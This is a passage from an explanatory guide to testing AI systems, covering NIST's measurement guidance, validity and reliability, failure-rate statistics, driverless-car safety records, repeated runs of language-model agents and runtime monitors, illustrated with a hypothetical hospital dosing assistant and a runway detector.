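MEASURE 2.3 calls for an organisation to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment. NIST reasons that tests on stored data only approximate expected use, so they cannot show directly whom a system will harm or how. Its suggestions include testing in unoptimised conditions, measuring delays as well as errors, and documenting every difference between the test setting and the real one.

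The hospital could run a simulated night shift with mannequins in place of patients. Nurses would use the normal workstations and network while alarms and colleagues interrupted them. Observers would record the dose each nurse prepared, which could be wrong even if the assistant's answer was right.

The software around the model also has to match the deployed system. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends reproducing the system's memory, earlier interactions and connections to other tools, while isolating the test from live services. If the hospital started a new session for every test question, it would miss faults that depend on earlier conversation, like the one Jung and colleagues found.

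The simulation can also test the safety threshold's assumption that staff catch nine in ten dangerous answers. Suppose testers plant 40 dangerous answers and the nurses notice 30, a catch rate of 75%. Keeping to one dangerous dose a year would then require an error rate of 1 in 18,250, not 1 in 7,300. Even 75% may overstate the usual catch rate, because nurses who know they are being watched probably check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night. The hospital should record that difference along with the result.

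### Validity, reliability and their limits

Under MEASURE 2.5, an organisation shows that a system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. NIST distinguishes three kinds of validity, and a test can fail on any of them.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. If the hospital wants to know whether patients get the right dose, as in the maternity example, a test of how accurately the assistant quotes the guide lacks construct validity. Epic's use of billing codes to represent sepsis had a similar weakness.

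*Internal validity* means that no other factor explains the result. If the hospital introduces the assistant in the same month as a new training course, either could have caused a fall in dosing errors. The hospital could separate their effects by giving everybody the course but introducing the assistant on only half the wards, chosen at random.

*External validity* means that the result holds beyond the cases in the test. NIST's AI 800-3, a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation published in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is an estimate for the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). If the assistant answers 485 of 500 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is 97%. Its generalized accuracy is less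 certain, especially if the 500 questions cover only 50 of the drugs in the guide.

Testing reliability requires repeating questions, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong dose for one drug in one attempt out of 20. A test that asks the question once has a 95% chance of missing the fault. Asking it 20 times reduces that chance to about 36%, if the attempts are independent. The hospital should repeat the questions where an error would do the most harm, such as those about blood thinners.

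The statement of limits should be specific enough for a nurse manager to act on. It might specify that the results cover adults on four general wards, questions in English and one edition of the guide, and that nobody has tested questions about patients on dialysis. NIST also suggests logging the input whenever somebody tries to use the system beyond its range of validity. The hospital could use those logs to judge whether dialysis questions are common enough to justify extending the tests.

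### Showing that the system fails safely

Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when used beyond its knowledge limits. The safety metrics should cover reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times for failures. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore meets only part of the requirement.

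The playbook's suggested actions for 2.5 and 2.6 can form a test plan:

1. *Define the operating conditions.* The hospital takes these from the written domain, including the relations between conditions, such as needing a kidney test for certain drugs.
2. *Test in simulation first.* Only an assistant that passes there goes on to a trial on a ward.
3. *Stress the system under likely difficulties.* Examples are a shift change, when many nurses log in at once, and a week in which pharmacists revise dozens of doses.
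4. *Go beyond the known limits.* Pharmacists and midwives write questions that the assistant should refuse, since they know which mistakes look reasonable.
5. *Repeat the conditions of past incidents and near-misses.* The hospital's own medication-error reports might include a misplaced decimal point or two drugs with similar names.
6. *Break parts of the system deliberately.* Engineers call this chaos engineering. They might disconnect the drug guide in the middle of an answer, on a copy that no patient depends on.
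7. *Document where the system failed safely.* The record lists each condition with its result.

The last step might produce a record like this one, with invented results.

| Condition | Safe response | Safe responses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Drug guide offline | No dose, and the pharmacist's phone number | 50 of 50 |
| Five times the usual number of users | A complete answer or none | 47 of 50 |
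| Expired edition of the guide | No dose, and an alert to the pharmacy | 50 of 50 |
| Question partly in English and partly in Spanish | No dose, and the pharmacist's phone number | No trials |

Under heavy use, three answers broke off before the instruction to halve the dose. The hospital could fix the fault and repeat the test, or limit the number of users and test the assistant at that limit. It cannot assume that the assistant refuses mixed-language questions just because the domain excludes them. Fifty safe responses out of 50 are encouraging but too few to support a claim about rare failures.

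NIST also expects organisations to practise their incident response and measure how long it takes. The hospital could time how quickly the pharmacy can switch off the assistant on every ward after someone reports a dangerous dose at 3 a.m.

### Passing inside, at the edge and outside

A correct answer is not always a pass. What testers should accept depends on where the case lies in relation to the operating domain.

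| Position | Question to the assistant | Pass | Failure that looks like a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Maximum dose of a named painkiller for a patient aged 60 | The guide's dose, with the patient group and page | A polite refusal |
| At the edge | The same question for a patient who turns 18 tomorrow | No dose today, and the adult dose tomorrow | The adult dose today, with a note about the patient's age |
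| Outside | The dose of an antibiotic for a newborn | No dose, and the question goes to the duty pharmacist | The correct dose for a newborn |

If the hospital has no evidence about doses for newborns, testers should count even a right answer in the last entry as a failed refusal. One right answer gives little reason to expect another, and it encourages the nurse to ask again.

Edge cases are harder for the runway detector because its sensors are imprecise. Its domain includes vertical path angles from −2.2° to −3.8°. Suppose the aircraft can measure that angle to within 0.1°. Between −2.1° and −2.3°, the software cannot reliably determine whether the aircraft is inside the domain. In that band, testers could accept either a correct runway marking or a message that the detector is unavailable, but not a wrong marking. From −2.3° to −3.7°, the detector has to meet its full accuracy requirement.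 On approaches shallower than −2.1°, the software passes if it removes the marking and warns the crew. The test also needs a time limit, because the aircraft keeps descending while an unsupported marking stays on the screen.

Testers should report the three groups separately, since a combined score can hide a serious fault. The hospital tolerates one dangerous dose a year, which allows ten dangerous answers if staff catch nine of them. Suppose four of the 200 daily questions are outside the domain, or 1,460 a year, and the hospital treats any dose given in reply as dangerous. An assistant that refused 95% of them would still give 73 dangerous answers a year, more than seven times the limit of ten, even if it made no other mistakes.

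The hospital could split its allowance equally, with five dangerous answers a year inside the domain and five outside. The assistant would then have to give fewer than 1 dangerous answer per 14,300 or so questions inside the domain and fewer than 1 per 292 outside it. The outside limit is probably still too high, because staff may catch fewer of those errors when the dose comes straight from the guide.

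### When privacy conflicts with accuracy

NIST warns that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy, particularly when data are sparse. The dosing assistant has a simpler version of this problem, because details that help identify patients also determine their doses.

Suppose the hospital's privacy officer wants the form to send weight in 20 kg bands instead of exact figures. For a patient in the 50–70 kg band and a drug dosed at 5 mg per kilogram, the assistant would use the middle of the band and recommend 300 mg. A patient who weighs 50 kg should have 250 mg, so 300 mg would be a 20% overdose. A patient who weighs 70 kg should have 350 mg and would get about 14% too little. Neither error matters much for some drugs, but for others the overdose could cause injury.

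The hospital can avoid most of this conflict by calculating doses on the nurse's workstation. The assistant could return the rule "5 mg per kilogram", and an ordinary calculator on the workstation could multiply it by the patient's exact weight, which would never leave that computer. Similarly, if the guide halves a dose when a kidney function test falls below a certain value, the workstation needs to send only whether the patient's result is below that value. Sending a band instead of the exact result does not reduce accuracy when the bands match the guide's own divisions.

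Some conflict remains in the logs because a pharmacist investigating an overdose needs the patient's exact weight, but keeping it makes the patient easier to identify. The hospital could store exact values for 30 days in a separate file that only the medication safety team can open, and keep only bands in the ordinary log. It could then test what pharmacists can no longer explain after 30 days by asking them to investigate some planted errors using the ordinary log alone.

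Measurements like these can show how large a trade-off is, but NIST acknowledges that they do not settle how to resolve it. NIST asks for transparent and justifiable decisions, so in practice a named person at the hospital should sign off on the choice of 30 days and give the reason.

### What the newer NIST drafts add

NIST uses the term TEVV for test, evaluation, verification and validation. On 7 August 2026 it published AI 200-2, a draft method for planning this work. It took comments until 6 October, so the text may still change. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes how an organisation uses the method to build its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

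The draft has four stages, which the risk consultant Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists by name. A hospital might apply them to the dosing assistant as follows:

1. *Articulate and organize*: managers and pharmacists agree on what they need to learn, such as whether night staff receive dangerous doses.
2. *Define and construct*: they define "dangerous", write the questions and plan the simulated shift.
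3. *Apply and measure*: testers run the simulation and the question set, and collect the results.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate*: the hospital compares the results and asks what they support. If the assistant does well on the question set but badly on the simulated shift, somebody has to find out why before release.

The final stage is useful because a team can easily stop thinking once every row in its table of requirements and thresholds has a pass. Marks reports that the draft also warns about Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people treat it as a target. If developers adjust the assistant until it passes the same 500 questions, its score will rise faster than its accuracy on the wards. The hospital can limit this by regularly replacing its private questions with ones the developers have never seen. Similarly, in a testing programme launched in July 2026,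 NIST runs volunteers' models on data the developers have not seen (NIST, 2026).

Gasser et al. (2026) go further in *AI's Measurement Trap*, arguing that measurement systems themselves need continuous scrutiny. For the hospital, that would include checking whether wards with good test results report fewer dosing errors.

AI 800-2 covers a narrower subject, automated benchmarks for language models and agents. In these benchmarks, software gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. NIST announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), with comments open until 31 March. A team should therefore check for a later version before relying on the wording. The practices fall into three groups: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

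NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), they work best for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. The hospital can therefore use software to check every night whether the assistant's doses match the guide, but it still needs the simulated shift to test whether a tired nurse opens the linked page or phones the pharmacist after a refusal.

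### A voluntary framework without thresholds

None of these documents specifies how many wrong doses are too many. A hospital could set its limit at one dangerous answer in 50 and still follow every step in the framework. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper on military AI, argues that without enforceable thresholds, people with an interest in deploying a system end up choosing arbitrary tolerances without independent scrutiny. Its criticism is not aimed at NIST's framework in particular.

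The usual reply is that the right threshold depends on the use. IDx-DR's trial had a sensitivity target of 85%, which allows the software to miss up to 15 in every 100 cases of retinopathy. That can be reasonable for a slow disease when many patients would otherwise have no examination. A runway detector that missed 15 runways in 100 would be useless, but a limit strict enough for aircraft would be far too strict for the clinic. NIST leaves exact values to human judgement and wants safety work to follow each sector's guidelines. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* itself says that safety-critical systems need requirements specific to their application.

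The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also defends voluntary standards, arguing that they leave room for rapid technical change while ensuring accountability. Flexibility alone does not make anyone accountable, though, and the Chamber has an interest in the outcome because its members would have to comply with any binding rules.

The reply explains why NIST does not set one number for everyone, but others may not set the right one. Sector rules are uneven. The US Treasury released an AI risk framework for financial services with 230 control objectives in February 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, while EASA's detailed specifications for aviation are still a proposal. A general standard is unlikely to supply the missing numbers, because NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft Standard*, an outline for a future standard on TEVV, deliberately avoids prescribing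 methods in detail.

Even a binding threshold would help only if testers could show that a system meets it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) notes that TEVV can offer strong assurances but requires a deep understanding of how a system works, which people often lack for general-purpose AI. This is another reason to give the dosing assistant a narrow role and leave the arithmetic to a calculator.

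A hospital without a sector threshold can still restrict its own discretion in setting limits. It can have its medication safety committee, not the project team, approve each limit before testing starts, publish the limits and reasons to its staff, and ask pharmacists from another hospital to review them. If the assistant then fails a test, the committee should have to explain in writing any decision to relax a limit, such as from 1 in 7,300 to 1 in 50.

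## How much testing a safety claim needs

A hospital that has set a limit of 1 wrong dose in 1,000 questions still has to decide how many questions to test the assistant on. A hundred correct answers would be weak evidence that it meets the limit, because an assistant that gets 1 dose in 100 wrong has a 37% chance of answering all 100 correctly. Claims of lower failure rates need more tests to support them.

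### When no test fails

Let *p* be the unknown probability that any one test fails. A single test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want the value of *p* at which a clean result would be only 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. It is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

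| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 21,868 | 1 in 7,300 |

In the invented example, 50 safe responses in 50 trials with the drug guide offline therefore rule out only failure rates above about 6%. The last row uses the hospital's limit for dangerous doses. At 200 questions a day, the wards would take nearly four months to produce the number of questions in that row.

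The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such test runs would show no failures. The 95% does not mean that this assistant has a 95% chance of being good enough. That probability also depends on what the testers knew about the assistant beforehand.

### What one failure does

If the plan allows one failure, testers need more tests, because a system that fails too often is more likely to pass by luck than if no failures were allowed. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, they need 4,742 tests with at most one failure, or about 6,300 with at most two.

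Testers have to choose the plan before they start. Suppose they intend to stop at 2,995, see one failure, and carry on to 4,742 without another. Under that rule, an assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Each further extension raises the chance of passing.

Zero-failure plans also often reject good systems. An assistant that gets 1 dose in 3,000 wrong, a third of the allowed rate, has a 37% chance of answering 2,995 questions without an error. A hospital that can test with more questions should therefore use a plan that allows a few failures.

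Developers will usually want to fix whatever caused a failure, and the repaired system is a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair other than running the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

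### The assumptions behind the number

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but tests on video rarely are. If a runway detector passes on 3,000 frames from ten landings, the frames from each landing share a runway, a sky and a wet or dry surface. In the worst case, those shared features determine the result for every frame of a landing. The engineers then effectively have ten tests, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 26%.

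Testers also have to select cases so that each kind appears as often as it will in operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that software reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Pharmacists who invent test questions tend to include details that nurses leave out. A random sample from the ward's own log avoids that bias. A test set that pharmacists filled with difficult cases may find more faults, but its results can't be used in the formula either.

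The system must stay the same throughout testing, including the model version, the drug guide and the search settings. The marking must also be accurate. If pharmacists overlook a third of the wrong doses, 2,995 results with no errors found show only that errors they would notice are rarer than 1 in 1,000. The limit for all errors is then 1 in 667.

### How pooling hides a weak condition

Suppose engineers test the runway detector on 3,000 independent approaches, spread equally over 12 conditions such as haze, low sun and a wet surface, and it never fails. They can be 95% confident that its overall failure rate is below about 0.1%. But each condition had only 250 tests, so the limit for any one of them is about 1.2%. A detector that misses 1 runway in 100 in low sun would still have an 8% chance of passing all 250 low-sun tests.

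Even the pooled figure holds only if the 12 conditions are equally common in service.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 separately in each of the 12 conditions would take 2,995 tests per condition, or 35,940 in total, all without a failure. The team might accept a weaker limit for a rare condition because it adds little to the yearly total of failures, but passengers who encounter that condition would still face its full failure rate. It may be better to save tests by removing the condition from the operating domain until there is evidence that the system is safe in it.

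### Testing combinations

The same detector's landing cone has six parameters, so if engineers pick five levels of each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Combination testing uses a small selection of these that still includes every pair of levels from different parameters, such as the greatest distance with the steepest roll.

Six parameters with five levels each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 375. One test covers 15 of these, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and 25 are also enough. With the levels numbered 0 to 4, each of the 25 combinations of values for *a* and *b* gives one test, which sets the parameters to the remainders of *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b* after division by 5. Across the 25 tests, any two parameters take each pair of levels exactly once.

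These 25 tests are an efficient way to find faults that two parameters cause together, but they are much less effective at finding faults that need three. They include 500 of the 2,500 combinations of three levels. If the detector fails only when the greatest distance, the largest lateral angle and the steepest roll occur together, the plan has a one in five chance of including that case. Covering every combination of three levels takes 125 tests.

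Pairwise coverage also does not test values between the levels or parameters missing from the list, such as glare. It does not provide a failure rate, because the tests are spread evenly over the domain instead of matching how often aircraft fly in each part of it. One image per combination is weak evidence, since the detector may succeed at one runway and fail at another from the same position. Littlewood and Strigini attribute software failures to "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", and a designer cannot plan a test for an event they did not think of.

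### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The hospital could collect its 21,868 questions, but civil aviation has a much harder target. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. They argue that this is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

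Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and that failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

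Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. For an observer who has no prior view of the failure rate and has seen a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. To have a 50% chance of running for 10⁹ hours without failing, the program must first run for 10⁹ hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

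Road traffic has a less extreme target but raises the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

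Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing needed by much. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six faults. A system that reads ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the aviation target. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Early repairs help most because common faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

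These calculations predate current AI, but they apply to a trained model as much as to conventional code because they depend only on counts of successes and failures, not on how the software works.

### Other sources of confidence and what they assume

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) published a follow-up 18 years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, in which they denied having set a numerical limit on how dependable anyone can show a system to be. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that it moves as technology changes. Engineers have four main ways to raise it.

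*Simulation.* Faster computers can run far more tests than in 1993, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the software that checks each result work correctly. For a runway detector, the simulator also has to reproduce everything that affects the images. If it draws wet runways without glare, ten million simulated landings provide no evidence about how the detector handles glare. If 1 real approach in 10,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, simulation alone cannot support a claimed failure rate much below 1 in 10,000, because the detector might fail on all of those approaches.

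Architectural protection uses a second component to block the first one's errors. Suppose the dosing assistant states a wrong dose 1 time in 1,000, and a separate calculator fails to block 1 wrong dose in 1,000. If those failures are independent, a wrong dose gets through once in a million questions. The hospital could test each part with about 3,000 error-free trials, whereas testing the whole system would take 3 million questions, or 41 years of ward use.

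However, independence is a large assumption. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, where each version is wrong once in a million runs. They calculate that the three together would fail about once in 100 million hours if their errors were independent. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because an input that is hard for one team's program tends to be hard for the others. In the hospital, if a nurse mistypes a patient's weight, both the assistant and the calculator get the wrong number.

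Testers can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often the calculator stops the assistant's own wrong answers. If it stops 299 out of 299, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. Combined with a limit of 1 error in 1,000 questions for the assistant, that supports a claim that a wrong answer gets through on fewer than 1 in 100,000 questions. Confidence in this claim is at least 90%, allowing for the chance that either limit is wrong. But an assistant that makes 1 error in 1,000 questions would need to answer around 300,000 to produce 299 wrong answers. Testers can plant wrong answers instead, if they assume that planted errors resemble real ones.

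A good record with similar products is a reason to expect the next one to be good. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how likely a development method is to succeed again if it has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses. With no prior view of the method, the probability is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target. This calculation assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of similarity for software. The assumption is especially doubtful when a supplier has retrained a model on different data.

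Evidence about good practice has similar limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but notes that very high reliability is hard to show this way. The standard also prescribes stricter development practices for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that the standard's users still did not agree on what reliability they could claim for a system built with those practices.

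An organisation can use *staged exposure*, accepting a less demanding requirement at first and extending use as it gains failure-free experience. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this to claiming more than the technical evidence supports, because accepting the risk then becomes an open social and political decision. The approach assumes that the possible harm in the early stages is tolerable, that later stages resemble earlier ones, and that the system does not change between stages. The *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) rule can guide how fast to extend use. For an observer with no other evidence, a stage that doubles the total exposure has only a 50% chance of passing without a failure, while a stage that adds a tenth has a 91% chance.

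### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has built up exposure in this way within a limited set of cities, which it has expanded over time. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's own peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compares the rates of 11 types of crash with those of human drivers, derived from state mileage data and crashes reported to the police. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

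Whether that mileage is enough depends on the type of harm. Waymo's published benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over 56.7 million miles, which is enough to show a large reduction. But at the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance. Even if no deaths had occurred, the upper limit on the death rate would have been 5.3 per 100 million miles, almost five times the human rate. EVwire reported that the company's count had passed 220 million miles by March 2026. That is still short of the mileage needed to support a claim about deaths, which is 275 million miles if there are no deaths and about 435 million if there is one.

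The comparison group also affects the result. Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so a single national average would be too lenient in one city or too strict in another. A separate 2026 comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco (Streetsblog USA, 2026). The differences between cities may partly reflect which crashes count as reportable to the police in each.

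Reporting rules make it laborious to compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, while driverless cars are subject to different rules. Companies also do not have to disclose their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but nobody can calculate its competitors' crash rates without that figure.

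The IIHS results support Waymo's broader claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate. The results do not extend to a city with different weather or roads, and Waymo's page shows separate results only for cities with enough miles. Waymo also accumulated the miles over several years of software development, so the results reflect a series of software versions more than the current one.

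### Repeated runs of language models and agents

A language model's answers can vary between runs, and an average score doesn't show how much. For example, a hospital might test two hypothetical assistants that each answer 80% of questions about ten drugs correctly. The first is always right about eight drugs and always wrong about the other two, so the hospital could make it safe by excluding those two. The second is right four times out of five about every drug, so excluding particular drugs wouldn't remove the errors on the rest.

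*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times. If a share *q* of the runs succeeds, the task's consistency is (2*q* − 1)², and a model's score is the average over all tasks. The first assistant scores 1, while the second scores 0.36 and has a 33% chance of answering the same question correctly five times in a row.

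The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks: 165 from GAIA, which required browsing the web and handling files, and others from τ-bench, which simulated airline customer service. The researchers ran every task five times, rephrased the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail in a fifth of cases. They set the models' randomness setting to zero where they could, but results still varied, probably because of small rounding differences and changing loads on the suppliers' computers.

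Consistency was low across all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Overall reliability combines consistency, robustness and how well a model's confidence predicts success. Over 24 months of releases, it improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Most models handled failed tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request.

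The results cover two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, so they do not establish how a dosing assistant would behave. Five runs can expose only severe inconsistency, since five successes leave an upper limit of 45% on a task's failure rate. High accuracy gives little assurance of consistency until it is close to perfect on the hospital's own questions, at which point the model gives too few wrong answers to vary much between right and wrong.

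Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of benchmark testing. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

Repeating questions does not replace asking new ones, though. If the assistant answers 300 questions correctly ten times each, the hospital has 3,000 correct answers but only 300 independent questions. The upper limit on the share of questions the assistant gets wrong is still about 1%, because a fault tied to one drug will not appear if nobody asks about that drug. The hospital should spend most of its budget on new questions. To test different wordings, it can collect several nurses' versions of the same request.

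Leaked questions also reduce the count. If the model had seen 2,000 of 3,000 test questions in training, only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it handles new questions, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. An agent with web access may find the answers during the test, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new variants each time. Wrong answer keys make a model look worse than it is. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

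An average also hides how serious the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) states that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average score. The ranking of agents can also change with the sample of tasks and with the judge, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*.

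### Proving that a failure is possible

When sampling finds no failures, it also gives no lower limit above zero on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate one for a single fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and multiplying the probabilities of all the parts of an answer gives the exact probability that the model will produce it. The method uses patterns in the model's internal activity to search for answers that an automatic check labels harmful, then adds up their probabilities. The true probability of harm cannot be lower than this sum, even if the search misses most harmful answers.

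In experiments on small open models, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers with the same amount of computation as the search, and its upper limits on their rate ranged from about 4% to 28%. The search proved that harmful answers were possible in nearly every setting, but its lower limits on their rate were at most about 1 in 750,000. In those settings, the true rate was therefore above zero but could lie anywhere within a very wide range.

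(Their upper limits are slightly higher than the formula above would give, about 3.7/*n*, because they use a two-sided interval that reserves half of the 5% for the lower limit. A hospital that compares two suppliers' figures should check which version each used.)

The method could help the hospital disprove a supplier's claim that an assistant never states a dose for a newborn, but it cannot show that the assistant is safe, because a failed search may only mean the search was poor. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which suppliers of closed models seldom provide. Each result covers only one exact wording of one question, though the researchers plan to extend the method to populations of prompts.

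## Detecting when the system has left its domain

Test results apply only while a system stays within its tested role, so designers need a way to detect when it leaves that role. A *monitor* is a component that checks inputs, model behaviour or outputs during operation and can reject them. Dario and colleagues divide monitors into three kinds by what they check: the operating conditions, how closely the input resembles the training data, or the model's behaviour.

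### Three kinds of monitor

A *domain monitor* compares current conditions with the written operating domain. The runway detector's monitor reads the aircraft's position and attitude to check that the aircraft is inside the landing cone. Most domain monitors apply fixed rules to sensor readings, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. But these monitors need a source of data for every condition, and they miss anything the domain leaves out. For example, a monitor that checks only position and attitude won't detect a fogged camera lens.

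The rules a monitor uses can be wrong. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets numerical ranges for fog, rain, light and speed for a self-parking car, then uses software to refine the limits from simulated drives. One of the resulting rules rejects any speed above 43.79 km/h. Another accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light and fog if there is less than 1.84 cm of rain an hour. Both rules apply to a car doing 60 km/h in light rain, so an engineer has to resolve such conflicts before a monitor can use the rules.

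A *distribution monitor* checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. It can catch a fogged lens even if the domain definition doesn't mention fogged lenses. It misses the system's errors on inputs that resemble the training data.

A *behaviour monitor* examines what the model does with an input. It may check the model's internal activity, its confidence score, or whether several predictions agree. It may also check that the output is consistent, for instance by rejecting a runway marking that jumps between video frames. It misses errors that the model makes while behaving normally.

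*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the model's internal activity contains the features the model normally relies on. If those features are absent, the monitor discards the prediction, even when the image looks valid and the confidence score is high.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the different gaps with a traffic sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the training set covers, and only a behaviour monitor has much chance of catching that error.

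### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Distribution monitors are useful to the extent that models make more errors on unfamiliar inputs, but unfamiliarity and error are only loosely connected. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs of animals and vehicles in steps and gave them to an image classifier. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% after the first step, 55.2% after the second and 37.9% after the third. A monitor that rejected every photograph at the first step would have discarded about four right answers for each wrong one.

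The classifier also misclassified 6.3% of the original photographs, which came from the same collection as its training images, and 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. A distribution monitor isn't designed to catch these errors, because it checks only whether an input resembles the training data.

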